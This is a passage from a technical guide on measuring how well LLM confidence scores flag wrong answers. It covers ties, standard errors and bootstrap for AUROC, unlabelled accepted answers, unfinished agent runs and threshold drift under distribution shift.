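A team can also reduce the number of ties if the model's token probabilities are available. The Amazon researchers replaced each digit of the stated number with an average over all ten digits, weighted by their probabilities. On SST-2, this produced 630 distinct values instead of eight, and reaching 98% accuracy required rejecting 28.1% of the answers instead of 39.7%. AUROC across the four data sets rose only from 0.661 to 0.670, so most of the benefit came from having more thresholds. An evaluator who can't get token probabilities can at least report the number of distinct values and the share of answers with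 the most common value.

### Few errors

An accurate model makes few errors, so even a large test set may say little about how well confidence detects them. Hanley and McNeil give an approximate standard error for AUROC. Call the AUROC θ, the number of wrong answers w and the number of correct answers m. Then

SE² = [θ(1 − θ) + (w − 1)(Q₁ − θ²) + (m − 1)(Q₂ − θ²)] / (wm),

where

- Q₁ = θ/(2 − θ) is the probability that two random wrong answers both have lower confidence than one random correct answer
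- Q₂ = 2θ²/(1 + θ) is the probability that one random wrong answer has lower confidence than two random correct answers.

With 30 errors among 300 answers and an AUROC of 0.8, Q₁ is 0.667 and Q₂ is 0.711. The three terms in the brackets are 0.16, 0.77 and 19.13. Dividing their sum by 30 × 270 gives 0.00248, so the standard error is 0.050. A rough 95% interval runs from 0.70 to 0.90, which is wider than most of the differences between confidence methods in the earlier sections.

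| Wrong answers | Correct answers | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 270 | 0.050 |
| 30 | 2,970 | 0.049 |
| 150 | 150 | 0.026 |
| 300 | 2,700 | 0.016 |

Adding 2,700 correct answers to the first test barely helps, because the test has too few errors. The formulas for Q₁ and Q₂ assume score distributions of a particular shape. They also treat wrong and correct answers differently, so swapping the two in the first row would give 0.034. The result shows roughly how many errors a test needs, but it is not an exact interval.

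Recall is just as uncertain. If reviewers find 15 of the 30 errors, the 95% interval for recall runs from 31% to 69%. Small samples also inflate ECE (see the section on calibration).

Comparing two signals on the same answers is more precise than these intervals suggest. A set of unusually hard errors lowers both AUROCs, so part of the chance variation cancels in their difference. *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983) shows how to allow for the correlation between the two AUROCs. If each has a standard error of 0.05, the standard error of their difference is 0.07 when the signals score separate sets of answers, and 0.03 when they score the same answers and the correlation is 0.8.

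A paired bootstrap does the same for any measure, without assumptions about the score distributions:

1. Draw a new sample of the same size from the test answers, with replacement.
2. Calculate the measure for both signals on this sample, and subtract.
3. Repeat a few thousand times.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

If the range includes zero, the test hasn't shown which signal is better. If the measure is recall at a quota of 10%, each sample needs its own cut-off, because the cut-off also varies by chance.

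When questions or people have several answers each, the draws should be of whole questions or people, with all their answers. Suppose the 300 answers are ten runs on each of 30 questions, and the model tends to fail the same questions every time. The 30 errors may then come from only three or four questions. Drawing single answers would treat the errors as independent and make the range far too narrow. In the study of cancer treatment records, the unit to draw would be the patient.

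A bootstrap can't make up for having very few errors. In Yang's fact-checking test, the simpler system made two errors on 95 claims. About 13% of bootstrap samples would contain neither error, so their AUROC would be undefined.

Choosing the signal with the highest measured AUROC also tends to overstate how good that signal is. If ten signals all had a true AUROC of 0.8, with independent standard errors of 0.05, the highest measured value would average 0.88. The real inflation is usually smaller because signals on the same answers are correlated, but the chosen signal still needs to be tested on new answers.

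### Errors that nobody counts

Once a system is in use, the easiest labels to get come from the review queue. Accepted answers have no labels, so their errors aren't recorded. This can distort a measure in either direction. With signal C, suppose people review the four answers with a confidence of 0.5 and accept the six with 0.8. The true AUROC is 0.69. On the four reviewed answers alone, it is 0.5, since they all have the same score. If the team assumes that all the accepted answers are correct, the AUROC is 0.875.

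Recall can look too high if a team labels only the answers that people review. Suppose people review 200 of 1,000 answers and find 80 errors, while the 800 accepted answers contain another 40 that the team doesn't know about. The team would calculate a recall of 100% from its records, but the true recall is 80/120, or 67%. Labeling a random sample of the accepted answers as well would let the team estimate how many errors it missed.

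If the team audits a random 200 of the 800 accepted answers, it should find about ten errors. Inverse-probability weighting gives each audited answer a weight of 4, because it had a one-in-four chance of selection, and each answer from the review queue a weight of 1, because its selection was certain. The estimated number of errors is 80 × 1 + 10 × 4 = 120, which is the true total.

A smaller audit gives a less precise estimate of recall. With ten errors among 200 audited answers, the 95% interval for recall is about 53% to 81%. With two errors among 40, the same error rate, the interval is about 37% to 94%.

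A team can audit more answers near the threshold, where errors are more likely, as long as it weights each audited answer by the number of accepted answers it represents. Suppose it audits 80 of the 400 accepted answers closest to the threshold and finds six errors, then audits 40 of the other 400 and finds one. The weights are 5 and 10, so the estimate is 6 × 5 + 1 × 10 = 40 errors. Applying the raw rate of 7 in 120 to all 800 answers would give about 47.

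The same weights work for other measures. The Brier score becomes a weighted average of the squared differences. For AUROC, each pair is weighted by the product of its two answers' weights, provided the team selects answers independently. Every accepted answer needs some chance of selection, because no weight can represent a group that nobody audits. Mixing the audited answers into the normal queue without marking them helps keep reviewers from checking them more or less carefully than the rest.

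### Agent runs that never finish

Labels can also be missing because a task has no outcome. An LLM agent works through a task in many steps, and evaluators usually stop it after a fixed number. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Raghu, Pandey and Pandey, 2026) studies what happens when an evaluation leaves out the runs that reach this limit. Their ICML 2026 workshop paper, *Evaluator Failure Modes in Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, also describes the problem.

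In one experiment, the model Gemma 4 31B attempted 500 tasks in WebShop, a simulated online shop. The analysis excluded 192 runs with malformed output. Of the remaining 308, 163 finished and 145 reached the step limit. Evaluating only finished runs would drop 47.08% of this sample. The dropped runs were about three times as long as the finished ones (30 steps against 10), which suggests that their tasks were harder. The agent's stated confidence was almost the same in both groups, so it gave little warning that a run would not finish.

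To score confidence during a run, the researchers ask at every step for the probability of eventual success. They apply a proper score to each probability and average the results, giving early steps more weight (1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 in a three-step run). With the logarithmic score, where values closer to zero are better, the recalibrated confidence scored −0.816 on the finished runs. Including unfinished runs as failures improved the score to −0.657.

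The score improved because the agent's recalibrated confidence was fairly low and 145 more runs counted as failures, so the improvement doesn't mean that the agent did better. The same change worsened the score by 2.07 for a signal based on token probabilities, which averaged above 0.5. The result also depends on the assumption that all the unfinished runs would have failed. An evaluator could test this by letting a random sample of them continue past the limit.

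For triage, the assumption may be unnecessary. If every run that reaches the limit goes to a person, the useful forecast is whether the agent will succeed within the limit, so unfinished runs count as failures. The 192 malformed runs would count as failures too, because a team would still have to deal with those tasks. Raghu and colleagues exclude them because malformed output is probably related to how hard the task is, which would break the assumptions behind their score for unfinished runs.

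A second experiment shows that recalibrating confidence can improve one measure while barely changing another. On 201 runs of Tau2-Bench, a test of customer-service agents, most stated confidence values were near 0.90, 0.95 or 1. Recalibrating them with Platt scaling changed AUROC by only 0.010, about a third of a standard error, but improved the logarithmic score by 5.67, about 43 standard errors.

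The raw confidence had a logarithmic score 5.66 worse than a constant equal to the success rate, while the recalibrated version scored 0.008 better. Recalibration only brought the signal about level with the constant, but a reader who saw only the large improvement in score might think it had made the signal useful. The size of the improvement also depends on where the evaluator caps a confidence of 1. Both experiments used one model and one way of running it, so results for other agents may be very different.

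### When the task or the model changes

A test result describes the questions and the model in the test. If either changes, the measures can fail separately. Suppose a threshold accepts 80% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. A harder batch of questions triples the error rate, but the scores of correct answers and of wrong answers keep the same distributions:

| Share of all answers that are wrong | Accepted | Error rate among accepted answers |
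|---|---|---|
| 10% | 74% | 2.7% |
| 30% | 62% | 9.7% |

AUROC doesn't change, but a team with a 5% limit now exceeds it. Calibration also gets worse. If answers with a score of 0.9 were right 90% of the time in the first batch, they are right only 70% of the time in the second. The team could notice this change without labels, because the number of reviews per thousand answers rises from 260 to 380.

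A change that adds confident errors is more dangerous. AUROC also falls, but the number of reviews may stay the same. Two studies of images found this. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models that analyse satellite data, with distortions such as cloud and motion blur. Confidence was related to correctness on clean images but became unreliable for selecting errors on distorted ones, and the models' own confidence didn't reveal the change. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) reports that classifiers became confidently wrong as the images moved further from the training data. It recommends pairing a confidence threshold with a separate check for unfamiliar inputs.

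Results for LLMs are mixed. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) set thresholds on one set of questions and applied them to another. Thresholds from MMLU, a set of exam questions, accepted no answers from the Qwen and Gemma models on ARC, a set of science questions. The same happened between two sets of trivia-style questions. This failure is safe because no errors get through, but people would have to review every answer.

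In contrast, *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) found that thresholds transferred fairly well between two benchmarks of long factual texts. The error rate on the new benchmark roughly matched the target, especially for strict targets, but the trade-off between risk and coverage was worse than on the original benchmark.

Recalibration can also stop helping when the data changes. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) trained several methods of estimating confidence on one task or language and tested them on others. When the language changed, the paper's main method had an ECE of 0.08 and a Brier score of 0.14, compared with 0.14 and 0.17 for raw token probabilities. A variant that also used token probabilities had a low ECE on the original task, but when it was trained on one set of mathematics problems and tested on another,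 its ECE and Brier score were both worse than those of the raw probabilities.

After a known change, such as a new model, prompt or type of document, a team should set the threshold again using labels from the new conditions. The study of transferred thresholds found that fewer than 50 labelled examples could not guarantee an error rate of at most 10%. Even if a team checked 25 accepted answers and found no errors, it could only conclude with 95% confidence that the error rate was at most about 11%.

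The model or the questions users ask can change without notice, so a team needs to check for changes regularly. It can track the mix of question types as well as the share of answers below the threshold. Rerunning a fixed set of labelled questions can help detect a change in the model, but not in the questions users ask. To find new confident errors, the team needs labels on current accepted answers, so the random audit has to continue after launch. For example, a team might audit 100 accepted answers each month and investigate if it finds at least seven errors. With a true error rate of 3%, it would raise a false alarm in about 3% of months. If the rate rose to 10%, it would have an 88% chance of noticing in the first month.
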